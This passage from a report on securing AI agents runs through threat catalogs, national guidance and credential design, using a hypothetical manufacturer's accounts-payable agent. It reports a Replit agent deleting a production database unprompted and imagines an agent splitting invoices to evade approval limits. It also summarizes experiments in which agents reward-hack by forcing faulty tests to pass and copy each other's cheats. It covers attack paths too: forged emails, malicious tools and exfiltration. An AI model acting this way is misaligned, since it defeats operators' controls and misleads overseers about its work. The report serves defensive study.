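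Sotiropoulos defines "rogue agents" as compromised or malicious agents, but the example in that entry is a Replit coding agent that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. No attacker was involved. A team that skips the entry because none of its agents are malicious could miss the split invoice.

A general list can't rank one company's risks, but it can help the company decide where to look first. OWASP (2026) has revised its separate list for applications built on language models, and "excessive agency" now ranks third. The term roughly means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, as with the accounts-payable agent's access to bank details. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells agent security, said in the announcement that this was the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident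 data. He said the two agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

The US nonprofit MITRE maintains MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of methods for attacking AI systems. ATLAS sorts them into tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques for reaching those goals. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques as of November 2025, a month after an update added 14 techniques aimed at agents. The techniques in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include finding credentials in an agent's configuration and using its tools to send data out. An early 2026 update, which Zenity contributed to, added a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools.

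ATLAS is most useful for the malicious-tool path, because it breaks an attack into steps that a security team can look for. MITRE (2026) matched attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source agent with the malicious skills, to ATLAS techniques and mapped the sequence of steps to find the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The manufacturer can look for a similar chokepoint in its table. Four of the five paths cause a loss only when the clerk releases a payment, so that is the best place for a strict check. But ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it doesn't readily cover an agent that splits an invoice unprompted.

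The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group risks by their source instead, in five classes:

- Privilege covers the agent's unnecessary power over bank details.
- Design and configuration includes permissions that a system checks only at start-up.
- Behavior includes the split invoice.
- Structural risks arise from connections, such as the agent's reliance on another agent's orders.
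- Accountability is about whether anyone can work out afterwards what caused an action.

Accountability covers a gap in the table, because separate logs can hide which agent or design choice caused a bad payment. OWASP's longer catalog of 17 threats includes poor traceability, but its agentic top ten has no separate entry for it. But the five classes are too broad to suggest specific attacks, and none focuses on a clerk who trusts the agent too much.

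The agencies object that OWASP's list and ATLAS concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. The objection is only partly fair. The OWASP list they name is the 2025 one for language-model applications, but OWASP also has a list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading. ATLAS had also added its first large set of agent techniques about seven months before the guidance came out. Still, no catalog would show that this manufacturer's address-correction tool also changes bank details, so the team should draw its own paths first and then use the catalogs to look for gaps.

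### When every part works as intended

Some harm comes from how components interact, even when each one works as designed. Suppose a fraudster sends the manufacturer a plausible quote for spare parts, and the purchasing agent creates an order within its spending limit. The fraudster then sends an invoice, which the accounts-payable agent correctly matches to the order. The payment system confirms that the amounts agree, and the clerk sees a matched invoice and releases the money. Nobody has checked whether the company wanted the parts or received them.

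Reviewing each component separately would probably reveal nothing wrong, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. These methods cover the whole system, including the models, people, guardrails, data, tools and hardware. Analysts can use them on a running or planned system to find security problems, judge the risk to the organization's mission and choose remedies. After an incident, they can use a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), to look for system-level causes.

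At the manufacturer, this means asking what each part of the system assumes another has already checked. The accounts-payable agent treats an order as proof that someone wanted the goods, while the purchasing agent may rely on the payment stage to catch fraud. One remedy is the old accounting rule of paying only after the warehouse confirms delivery. That confirmation comes from outside the chain of agents and is hard to fake with an email.

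The agencies' example of a structural failure begins with a small flaw in how agents hand work to each other. The agents keep replanning until they overload the system. Parts of it fail, some agents invent results, and others accept these as true. With the system weakened, an agent picks a malicious tool, which spreads false information and exposes sensitive data. The agencies don't work through an STPA-Sec analysis of any agent, so a team new to the method will need to learn it elsewhere.

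### When the agent itself is the threat

The accounts-payable agent might split an invoice to stay under the approval limit, because its task is to pay every bill on time. Doing so could be a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits though nobody told it to. OWASP's catalog defines misaligned behavior as something that can arise without direct malicious input, but in its example of an expense-claims agent, an attacker exploits the agent's preference for speed. A team that copies the example could leave out the case with no attacker.

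*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating starts and spreads among agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a session of an AI model, counted once per round. The agents worked on programming problems, usually with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Their instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it forced the faulty test to pass.

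Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

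Catching the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record also cheated, possibly because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, with 20% of agents cheating afterwards. If the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

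Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, none of it labeled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but warnings held it to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The evidence on whether agents keep cheating is mixed. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

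It is uncertain how far these results apply to invoices. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting. The manufacturer would have to test its own agents and retest them after changing models.

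The experiments still give the team a reason to treat a shared record as an entry point, even if only the company's own agents write to it. If the record marks a split invoice as "paid", other agents may learn that splitting works. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For invoices, the equivalent would be a check that the agents can't see or influence. Deleting rejected shortcuts from the record might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

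### How threat models fail

A threat model covers only the agents that someone has listed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gives the best-known figure on unlisted agents, from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. The title slightly overstates the finding, because the agents respondents reported were no longer unknown. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The survey suggests that unlisted agents are common, but 82% may not be a reliable estimate for companies in general.

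Respondents most often reported unlisted agents in internal automation (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). An inventory that covers only products the company bought would miss many of these. Agents can also drop off the list while they are still running, and a forgotten agent may keep its credentials for years. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's report on the same survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organizations review agents' permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents.

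An agent's permissions can also expand after the review that approved them. The procurement scenario depends on a company that checked only at launch. The manufacturer could make a similar mistake without giving its agent any new tools. Suppose that after six months without incident, it lets payments under $1,000 go out without the clerk. The table's statement that the company can stop a false invoice before release would then be wrong for small payments, and the agent could bypass the clerk by splitting large ones.

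Adding a tool can create new paths through the tools an agent already has. At launch, the accounts-payable agent had no tool that could send anything outside the company. If somebody later adds a tool for replying to suppliers, the nine combinations of entry point and action become twelve. Zenity describes how attackers can hide sensitive data in an agent's ordinary-looking actions, such as emails or record updates. With the reply tool, a stranger's email could lead the agent to reply with another supplier's prices, even though the mail search and order lookup work as before. The company therefore needs the path owners to approve each new tool before anyone connects it.

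## How national cybersecurity guidance adds to general AI frameworks

After ranking its attack paths, the manufacturer has to decide whose advice to follow in closing them. General AI frameworks are meant to help an organization manage all the risks of its AI systems, from unfair decisions to leaked data. National cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies have written more specific advice on security, some of which now covers agents directly. Much of the advice on agents is unfinished, and NIST has not yet published a draft of its security controls for them.

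### What the general frameworks ask for

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. An organization sets policies and responsibilities (govern), works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong (map), assesses those risks (measure) and decides what to do about them (manage). Security is one of several qualities to assess, along with fairness, privacy and safety.

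With this framework, the manufacturer would record that its accounts-payable agent might pay a fraudster, put someone in charge of that risk and decide how to treat it, but the framework does not specify which permissions to remove. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that, for cybersecurity risks, the AI framework refers readers to other NIST documents, including the Cybersecurity Framework. They add that NIST is revising the AI framework.

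NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI comes closer to addressing the security of AI agents. It describes indirect prompt injection and suggests more than 200 actions across 12 kinds of risk. But it mainly covers systems that produce text, images and other content, so it has little guidance on a system that moves money under a company account.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. Under the standard, a company sets policies, assigns roles, assesses the effects of its AI systems and keeps improving the process. An outside auditor can certify the company, which may reassure customers. But the certificate covers the company's management system, so a certified company can still give an agent too much access.

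The EU AI Act is the only one of these frameworks that is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. The recruiter's CV-scoring system from the first section would probably count as high-risk because the Act lists hiring among its high-risk uses, but the accounts-payable agent probably wouldn't. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

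### Turning the frameworks into security controls

The current version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 results that a security program should achieve, such as managing the identities and credentials of everyone who uses a system. In the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues add what changes for each result when AI is involved. They look at each one from three angles: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each angle, they propose a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Where AI changes nothing, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply."

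Megas and colleagues rank measures for securing AI systems by priority. The top priority is to give each system a traceable identity, limit its permissions and keep logs. Preventing unauthorized software is priority 2, with the advice that companies should usually restrict, isolate or forbid an agent's ability to run arbitrary code. Assessing critical suppliers before buying from them is priority 3, or "foundational". Companies might rank it higher if they use third-party tools like postmark-mcp, an email tool that copied its users' mail to its developer. Megas and colleagues say that "foundational" doesn't mean unimportant, and they call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on field experience and expert judgment.

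The profile's breadth limits its use for securing agents. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined and cover systems ranging from restaurant demand forecasting to teams of agents, so someone securing an agent has to pick out the relevant remarks from long tables.

A second NIST project covers specific safeguards in more detail. It builds on *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, a catalog of safeguards, or "controls," that organizations can adapt to their needs. An "overlay" adapts the catalog to one kind of system, for example by selecting controls, filling in details the catalog leaves open and explaining how the controls apply. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents.

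The two agent overlays could become the most useful NIST documents for anyone securing an agent. So far, NIST has published a concept paper for the whole project (August 2025) and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay (January 2026). When NIST updated the project page on October 20, 2026, the agent overlays were still only proposed use cases.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is a program of work and sets no requirements. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: helping industry develop agent standards while promoting US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) adds that the initiative also aims to help agents from different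 makers work together. A common way for agents to identify themselves would help the manufacturer, whose agents already depend on each other's work.

Countries also compete to some extent over who writes the standards. The NIST center that runs the initiative has the task of ensuring US "dominance" of international standards in this field and guarding against foreign rules it considers burdensome, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A company selling in several countries may therefore have to meet more than one set of expectations.

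In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles for the cybersecurity of AI. It then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a European Standard based on it, EN 304 223. The requirements cover AI systems in general, but one of them suits agents well. Under that requirement, an AI system that connects to other systems should get only the permissions it needs to function, and someone should assess the risk of those permissions.

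### Drafts and finished documents in December 2026

The names of the US documents have become confusing because President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Federal agencies now use "SI" for "AI", even for ordinary chatbots and forecasting programs. NIST renamed its overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS but did not change documents it had already published. The Cyber AI Profile and the "Cyber SI Profile" are the same project.

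That profile is still at an early stage. Megas and colleagues released a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, and planned to release an "initial public draft" during 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A final version will probably need another round of comments.

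On November 9, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the effects of those attacks. The taxonomy is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary, so it could help a team name its attack paths. NIST leaves detailed practice to future guides.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Specific to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Final (2023), under revision | No |
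| NIST generative AI profile | Final (2024) | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final (2023) | No |
| EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement | Law, applying to listed high-risk uses from December 2027 | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Final (2020) | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | In places |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed, no draft | Yes |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks | Draft, open for comment until December 18 | Yes |
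| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | No |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Final (May 2026) | Yes |

### The joint guidance

The last row of the table lists the document that earlier sections draw on most. Six agencies published it on May 1, 2026: the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK, and two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). They wrote it for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it mainly covers agents built on large language models.

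After setting out five classes of risk, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners arrange their advice by four stages in an agent's life:

- **Design**, mainly for developers. The agent should have a separate identity, and fixed control flows should keep its planning within its authorized goals.
- **Development**, for developers and vendors. They should test the agent in simulated environments, allow only approved versions of tools and be able to return to an earlier version that worked.
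- **Deployment**, for vendors and operators. An agent should start with little access and independence and gain more only as evaluations support it. When it is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person.
- **Operation**, also for vendors and operators. They should monitor the agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

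The stages help readers find the relevant pages. The manufacturer didn't build its agent's model, so it can start with deployment and operation and use the earlier stages to decide what to ask its supplier. The agencies include no stage for retiring an agent, though the UK code and the ETSI standard do cover the end of a system's life. The gap matters because few organizations have their own formal process for retiring agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey.

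The agencies say AI security should be part of an organization's existing cybersecurity program. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and so face many of the same threats as other IT. Organizations already know how to manage identities, monitor systems and respond to incidents. The manufacturer would therefore cover the agent with the same access reviews and logging as its other systems, instead of leaving its security to a separate AI committee.

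But the agencies acknowledge that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. An access review may be designed for accounts that each belong to one person with a stable job, whereas an agent can create other agents to do parts of its task. An agent can also respond differently to the same request, so one successful test is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for ordinary software. Existing programs therefore seem suited to managing an agent's permissions and logs, but the security team will need new methods for testing it.

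The most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies suggest first considering whether a safer solution exists, such as dropping a repetitive task that adds little value. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency.

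### How other national advice compares

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write the joint guidance, which includes prompt-injection filters among many other measures and acknowledges that input controls only partly reduce the risk. In the Centre's December 2025 post, David C is more doubtful about filters and starts from the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. The two approaches are compatible, but David C's gives a busy team a clearer place to begin.

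Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Singapore was not involved in the joint guidance, but its framework is also voluntary. It recommends that organizations limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Like the joint guidance, it recommends limiting agents' access to tools and getting human approval for important actions.

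The documents differ mainly in what they permit. Singapore's authority asks an organization to judge whether a use is suitable and then set limits for it, but has no general rule against uses above low risk. It also pays more attention to users, such as the clerk who releases the manufacturer's payments. A company could reasonably use the Singapore framework to assign responsibilities and the joint guidance to choose security measures.

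Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and its French counterpart, ANSSI, took a more technical approach in their 2025 design principles for systems built on language models. The principles apply "zero trust", which means verifying each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The six agencies also recommend zero trust, so agreement on it extends beyond the five countries.

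### One requirement, from principle to setting

Following a single requirement is the easiest way to see how a general framework becomes a working safeguard. The manufacturer's worst attack path ran through a credential that lets its agent edit suppliers' bank details as well as their addresses.

Under the AI Risk Management Framework, the company should identify, assess and respond to this risk. It could satisfy the framework by listing "supplier fraud through the agent" in its risk register and naming the head of supplier records as the owner, without changing the agent's access.

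Security outcome PR.AA-05 in the Cybersecurity Framework calls for organizations to enforce and review a policy on access permissions that includes least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means, for example, that whoever changes the bank account for a payment can't also approve that payment. The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) adds that AI systems need their own permissions, separate from those of other users and programs, and that agents should get only the permissions their role requires. It gives this outcome top priority for securing AI systems because they can interact in complex and unpredictable ways.

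The profile links PR.AA-05 to 12 controls in the SP 800-53 catalog, including AC-6, least privilege. AC-6 covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it already applied to agents when NIST published the current catalog in 2020. Under AC-6, the company has to compare each of the agent's permissions with its assigned tasks, which require it to edit addresses but not bank details.

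One of the optional additions to AC-6, AC-6(8), prevents software that an organization specifies from running with higher privileges than the person using it. This would help against confused deputy attacks. NIST does not include AC-6(8) in any of its three standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organization has to decide to use it. An overlay for agents could recommend it.

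**The setting.** Finally, someone has to make the supplier register enforce the decision. Each time the agent calls the register, the check needs to establish which agent is calling, which employee it is working for, what it wants to do and to which record. The results might be:

1. The agent asks to read a supplier's record, and the register allows it.
2. The agent asks to correct the supplier's street address, and the register allows it.
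3. The agent asks to replace the supplier's bank account. The register refuses, and the software creates a request for a clerk to phone the supplier.

The third call fails no matter how convincing the email was, because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If the register can't give separate permissions for addresses and bank details, the company could put a small program in front of it that accepts only address changes. The agent would then have a credential for that program but not for the register.

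The check has to run on every call, and the six agencies recommend using a central service to run it. That way, if the company withdraws the agent's access to addresses at 2:00 p.m., the agent's next attempt to access them fails.

| Level | What the manufacturer does | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Records the risk and names an owner | An entry in the risk register |
| PR.AA-05 | Writes and enforces an access policy | The policy and the dates of reviews |
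| AC-6 | Compares permissions with tasks | A list with a reason for each permission |
| Setting | Blocks bank-detail changes by the agent | A test call that the register refuses |

A company could have good paperwork for the first three levels and still be exposed, since only the last level stops the call. The higher levels are still useful because they explain why the setting exists, so somebody is less likely to remove it later for slowing down corrections.

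Even the right setting would not stop payment of a false invoice that matches an order, so the company still needs the warehouse to confirm deliveries.

### How well the guidance holds up

The joint guidance is voluntary, so no regulator will fine the manufacturer for not following it. A company under pressure to automate may ignore it, especially if its competitors already have. But voluntary guidance can become binding. US law requires federal agencies to use the SP 800-53 controls, and a customer can write a published standard into a contract. The ETSI standard suits contracts better than the joint guidance because it separates requirements from recommendations. Voluntary guidance can also appear before binding rules apply. The six agencies published advice specific to agents in May 2026, more than a year and a half before the EU's requirement takes effect for the uses listed in the AI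 Act.

**Its practices are unranked.** The four stages contain 108 recommended practices, 60 of them for deployment and operation. The advice to log efficiently is listed the same way as the advice to prevent high-impact actions without human approval, so a small company could spend months on the easier items and leave a dangerous permission in place.

The agencies should have been able to provide a short list of first steps. The Canadian agency has published a top ten of AI security actions, which the joint guidance lists as further reading. The agencies do single out least privilege as critical, and warn that lapses can turn a minor fault in an agent into a catastrophe. They could also reply that the right order of steps depends on the organization, and that classifying an agent's actions, as they recommend, would help to determine it.

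**The guidance cites little evidence that its practices work.** The attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies give no figures for how much any practice reduces successful attacks. As they acknowledge, part of the reason is that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, and the tests only partly reflect real conditions. They say gaps like these make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

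This criticism is stronger for some practices than others. If the register rejects an agent's calls to edit bank details, the company has little need for a trial to show that the agent can't edit them. It only has to check that the setting works and can't be bypassed. It is harder to predict how well a "trust score" for agents would work, or a monitor that compares an agent's stated intentions with its behavior.

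The agencies also suggest having agents check each other's work, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but agents usually copied any accepted cheat they saw. If the manufacturer wants a second agent to approve payments, it should probably keep that agent from seeing what others have approved. The manufacturer should also back up that agent's decisions with a fixed rule.

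**The guidance's low-risk rule fits poorly with current use.** The agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense and support "mission-critical capabilities", but on the same page they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They later recommend extra approvals for high-stakes actions and special credentials for high-impact ones, though organizations that followed the rule would seldom need either.

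One reply is that high-risk industries also have low-risk tasks. An agent at a power company might sort requests for office repairs without any access to the grid. Another reply is that the agencies know many organizations will go further than advised and want them to have some protection.

These replies explain why the document contains both kinds of advice, but a company still can't tell which tasks count as low-risk, because the agencies never define the term. The accounts-payable agent handles confidential prices and prepares payments, so a strict reading would rule it out. A looser reading might allow it, because a clerk releases every payment. Correcting a supplier's address sounds harmless, but the credential needed to do it could also let the agent redirect every payment to that supplier. It therefore makes more sense to rate the risk of everything the agent's credentials allow than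 the risk of the task alone.

On that basis, the manufacturer can bring its agent closer to meeting the rule by removing the permission to change bank details. The agent would still handle sensitive data, so the manufacturer would be departing from the agencies' advice and should record who accepted that risk and why.

The agencies advise caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but do not say how to judge when that has happened. NIST's documents are unfinished, which suggests that standards, at least, are not yet mature.

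### Choosing among the documents

An organization should first find out which laws and standards it has to follow. A company whose agent screens job applicants in the EU needs to prepare for the AI Act. A US federal agency already has to use SP 800-53. A supplier whose customers ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification will need the certificate whether or not it makes the agent more secure.

The joint guidance is the best starting point for an operator who needs to secure an agent now, because it is finished and specific to agents. The operator can use its threat model to choose among the 60 deployment and operation practices, and postpone those that don't affect any serious path. An organization that builds AI systems, or wants to set terms for a supplier that does, will probably get more from the ETSI standard. Organizations that train or test highly capable agents can also consult the ten voluntary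 practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

A company that already organizes its security around the Cybersecurity Framework can use the Cyber AI Profile to find the items that AI changes most. It should note which draft it used, since Megas and colleagues warn that the profile could change significantly. If the company needs precise controls for an agent now, it can adapt them from SP 800-53, as in the AC-6 example, then compare its choices with NIST's agent overlays when they are published.

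An organization can follow several documents without repeating the same work. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO frameworks and the EU AI Act. The manufacturer could look up excessive agency, find the related controls and use the same evidence for each framework that requires it. For the bank-details path, the most convincing evidence would be a record of the test call that the register rejected, with the call's date and the agent's version.

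## Giving an agent an identity and credentials

The manufacturer's supplier register can refuse a change of bank details only if it can identify which agent is calling and whom the agent is working for. The company first has to decide whose identity the agent uses and how the agent proves it. It then has to decide what the agent's token permits, how long the token lasts, who checks it at each call and how to withdraw it. A poor choice at one stage can undo a good one at another. For example, limiting what the token permits does little good if the agent can also read an administrator's password in a configuration file.

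### An identity the agent can prove

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. NIST adds that this identity should be tied to the person or system operating the agent, so that someone is accountable for the agent's actions.

An agent could prove its identity with a stored password or API key, but anyone who copied the secret could then pose as the agent. With a key pair, the agent's software signs a message using a private key, and the service checks the signature using the matching public key. The private key never crosses the network. The agencies recommend this method, in the form of mutual TLS, for all calls that agents make to each other and to services. TLS is the protocol that secures ordinary websites. Usually only the site proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both sides do.

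A newly started agent needs a way to get its first key. SPIFFE, one of the standards that Booth and colleagues are considering for NIST's work on agents, leaves this to the platform that runs the agent. Software on the platform checks facts about the running agent, such as which approved package it came from, and issues a short-lived certificate if they match, so nobody has to save a secret in a file. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code, which is called attestation. This can expose tampering with the code, but it can't detect that a forged email has misled the agent, because the email leaves the code unchanged.

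It is less clear what counts as the same agent. Booth and colleagues ask which details an agent's identity should include, and whether the identity should be permanent or last for a single task. If the manufacturer replaces the model behind its accounts-payable agent, the register will not show the change, even though the new model may behave quite differently. Until there is a standard, the manufacturer could record the model version with the identity and issue a new identity whenever a change is big enough to require new tests.

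### One token for the user and the agent

An agent's own certificate doesn't show whose request it is carrying out. OAuth's token exchange standard, by Jones and colleagues, can add that. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to correct a supplier's address:

1. The clerk signs in to the company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and gets a token that identifies the clerk.
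2. The agent's software sends the server the clerk's token and the agent's own token. It also names the service it wants to call and the permission it needs.
3. The server verifies both tokens and checks that this agent may act for this clerk.
4. The server issues a new token with one field for the clerk and another for the agent. The token works only at the supplier register and allows only address corrections.
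5. The register verifies the new token, makes the change and logs both names.

The model takes no part in this exchange, so nothing it reads can change the names on the token.

The new token should allow only what the clerk and the agent are both permitted to do:

| Action | Clerk | Agent | Agent working for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a supplier's address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No |
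| Read another factory's orders | No | Yes | No |

Without this rule, the clerk could read the other factory's orders by asking the agent for them, which would make the agent a confused deputy. However, Jones and colleagues define only the format of the exchange and leave the policy to whoever runs the server. A company can therefore follow the standard and still issue tokens that carry all the agent's permissions. It should test both a request that the clerk isn't allowed to make and one that the agent isn't allowed to make.

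Some jobs run with no user signed in. An agent that sorts new invoices at 2:00 a.m., for example, has to work under its own identity alone. The company should give those jobs fewer permissions, since no user's permissions limit what the agent can do.

### A 90-day token and a 10-minute token

Traditional OAuth scopes can be broad: one might cover "edit suppliers" with no way to specify which suppliers. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets software request permission as specific as correcting one supplier's address.

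Suppose the manufacturer has 4,000 suppliers. The easiest approach is to give the agent one token that covers every supplier record for 90 days. The alternative is a just-in-time credential, which the server issues when the agent needs it for a task and which expires soon afterwards. In this example, the credential covers one record for 10 minutes.

| | Broad token | Just-in-time token |
|---|---|---|
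| Time valid | 129,600 minutes (90 × 24 × 60) | 10 minutes |
| Records covered | 4,000 | 1 |
| Records × minutes | 518,400,000 | 10 |

At ten records a second, a thief can copy all 4,000 records in the register in less than seven minutes, so even a 10-minute token would last long enough if it covered them all. The second token is therefore not 52 million times safer than the first. Against a thief who acts at once, most of its protection comes from the limit to one record.

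The time limit matters more when a thief finds the token later, for example in an old log. Someone who finds the broad token at a random point in its life has an average of 45 days left to use it. A just-in-time token in the same log would almost certainly have expired.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and credentials that expire when the job is complete instead of secrets that last for months. If an agent needs extra rights for part of a task, it should lose them as soon as that part is done. NIST observes that companies often run short-lived agents, but not all companies realize that the agents' credentials should be just as short-lived.

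The 10-minute token would not stop an attacker who hijacks the agent while the token is valid. If a forged email leads the agent to enter a false address, the request still reaches the register from the right agent, on behalf of the right clerk, with a valid token for the right supplier. The bank details are safe only because the token does not cover them.

It also fails if the agent can request new tokens at will. A hijacked agent requesting one supplier's token every second would have all 4,000 in 67 minutes. The authorization server should therefore require a reason that the agent can't invent, such as an open order with that supplier. It could also cap the number of tokens it issues each day. If the department handles about 60 invoices a day, a cap of 100 would rarely block legitimate work, and an attacker would need 40 days to get tokens for every supplier.

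Refresh tokens can cause the same problem without any hijacking. OAuth lets a program use these longer-lived credentials to get new access tokens without asking the user again. If the agent's software stores the refresh token beside the access token, a thief may get both, and the access token's short life then gives little protection.

### Binding a token to a key

A thief can use a copied bearer token, so NIST recommends protocols, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), that tie a token to its rightful sender.

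With DPoP, the agent's software creates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key. The server issues a token linked to the public key. For each call, the software then signs a short statement containing the address it is calling, the time and a unique number. The register accepts the call only if the signature matches the key linked to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce that signature.

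A thief who copies both the token and the private key can use the token, so the key needs better protection than the token. Some computers have a chip that signs messages without revealing the key. Even then, an attacker who controls the computer may be able to make the chip sign, though only while that control lasts. The agencies recommend that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

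### A central decision at each call

The agencies recommend that a central service, called a policy decision point, check every call. It checks each request against the current policy, so it can reject a valid token if the clerk has changed jobs since the server issued it.

When the agent requests an address correction, the register sends the decision point the agent's name, the clerk's name, the action and the supplier. The decision point returns "allow" or "deny", and the register still enforces the decision. The payment system and the order database use the same decision point, so the company can change a rule once for all three systems. NIST mentions a specification called AuthZEN that standardizes these requests and responses, which makes it easier to connect products from different vendors.

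Centralizing the decision has drawbacks. If the service fails, the manufacturer must either stop the agent or let it act unchecked. For changes to supplier records, stopping is clearly better because a clerk can make urgent corrections by hand. Some systems save recent decisions to avoid repeating requests, but a saved "allow" can remain in use after the permission behind it has ended. An attacker who gains control of the decision point could also approve anything, so very few people should be able to change its rules.

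Some access limits are hard to express as rules about single calls. Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether a user may see what an agent has compiled from several sources. For example, a clerk may be allowed to look up any one supplier's prices but not to have a table comparing all of them, yet 4,000 permitted lookups would produce that table.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

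The safest way to stop a model from leaking a credential is to keep the credential out of its context, because anything in the context may end up in an answer, a saved memory or the arguments of a tool call. EchoLeak showed how an attacker could get material from the context of Microsoft's Copilot.

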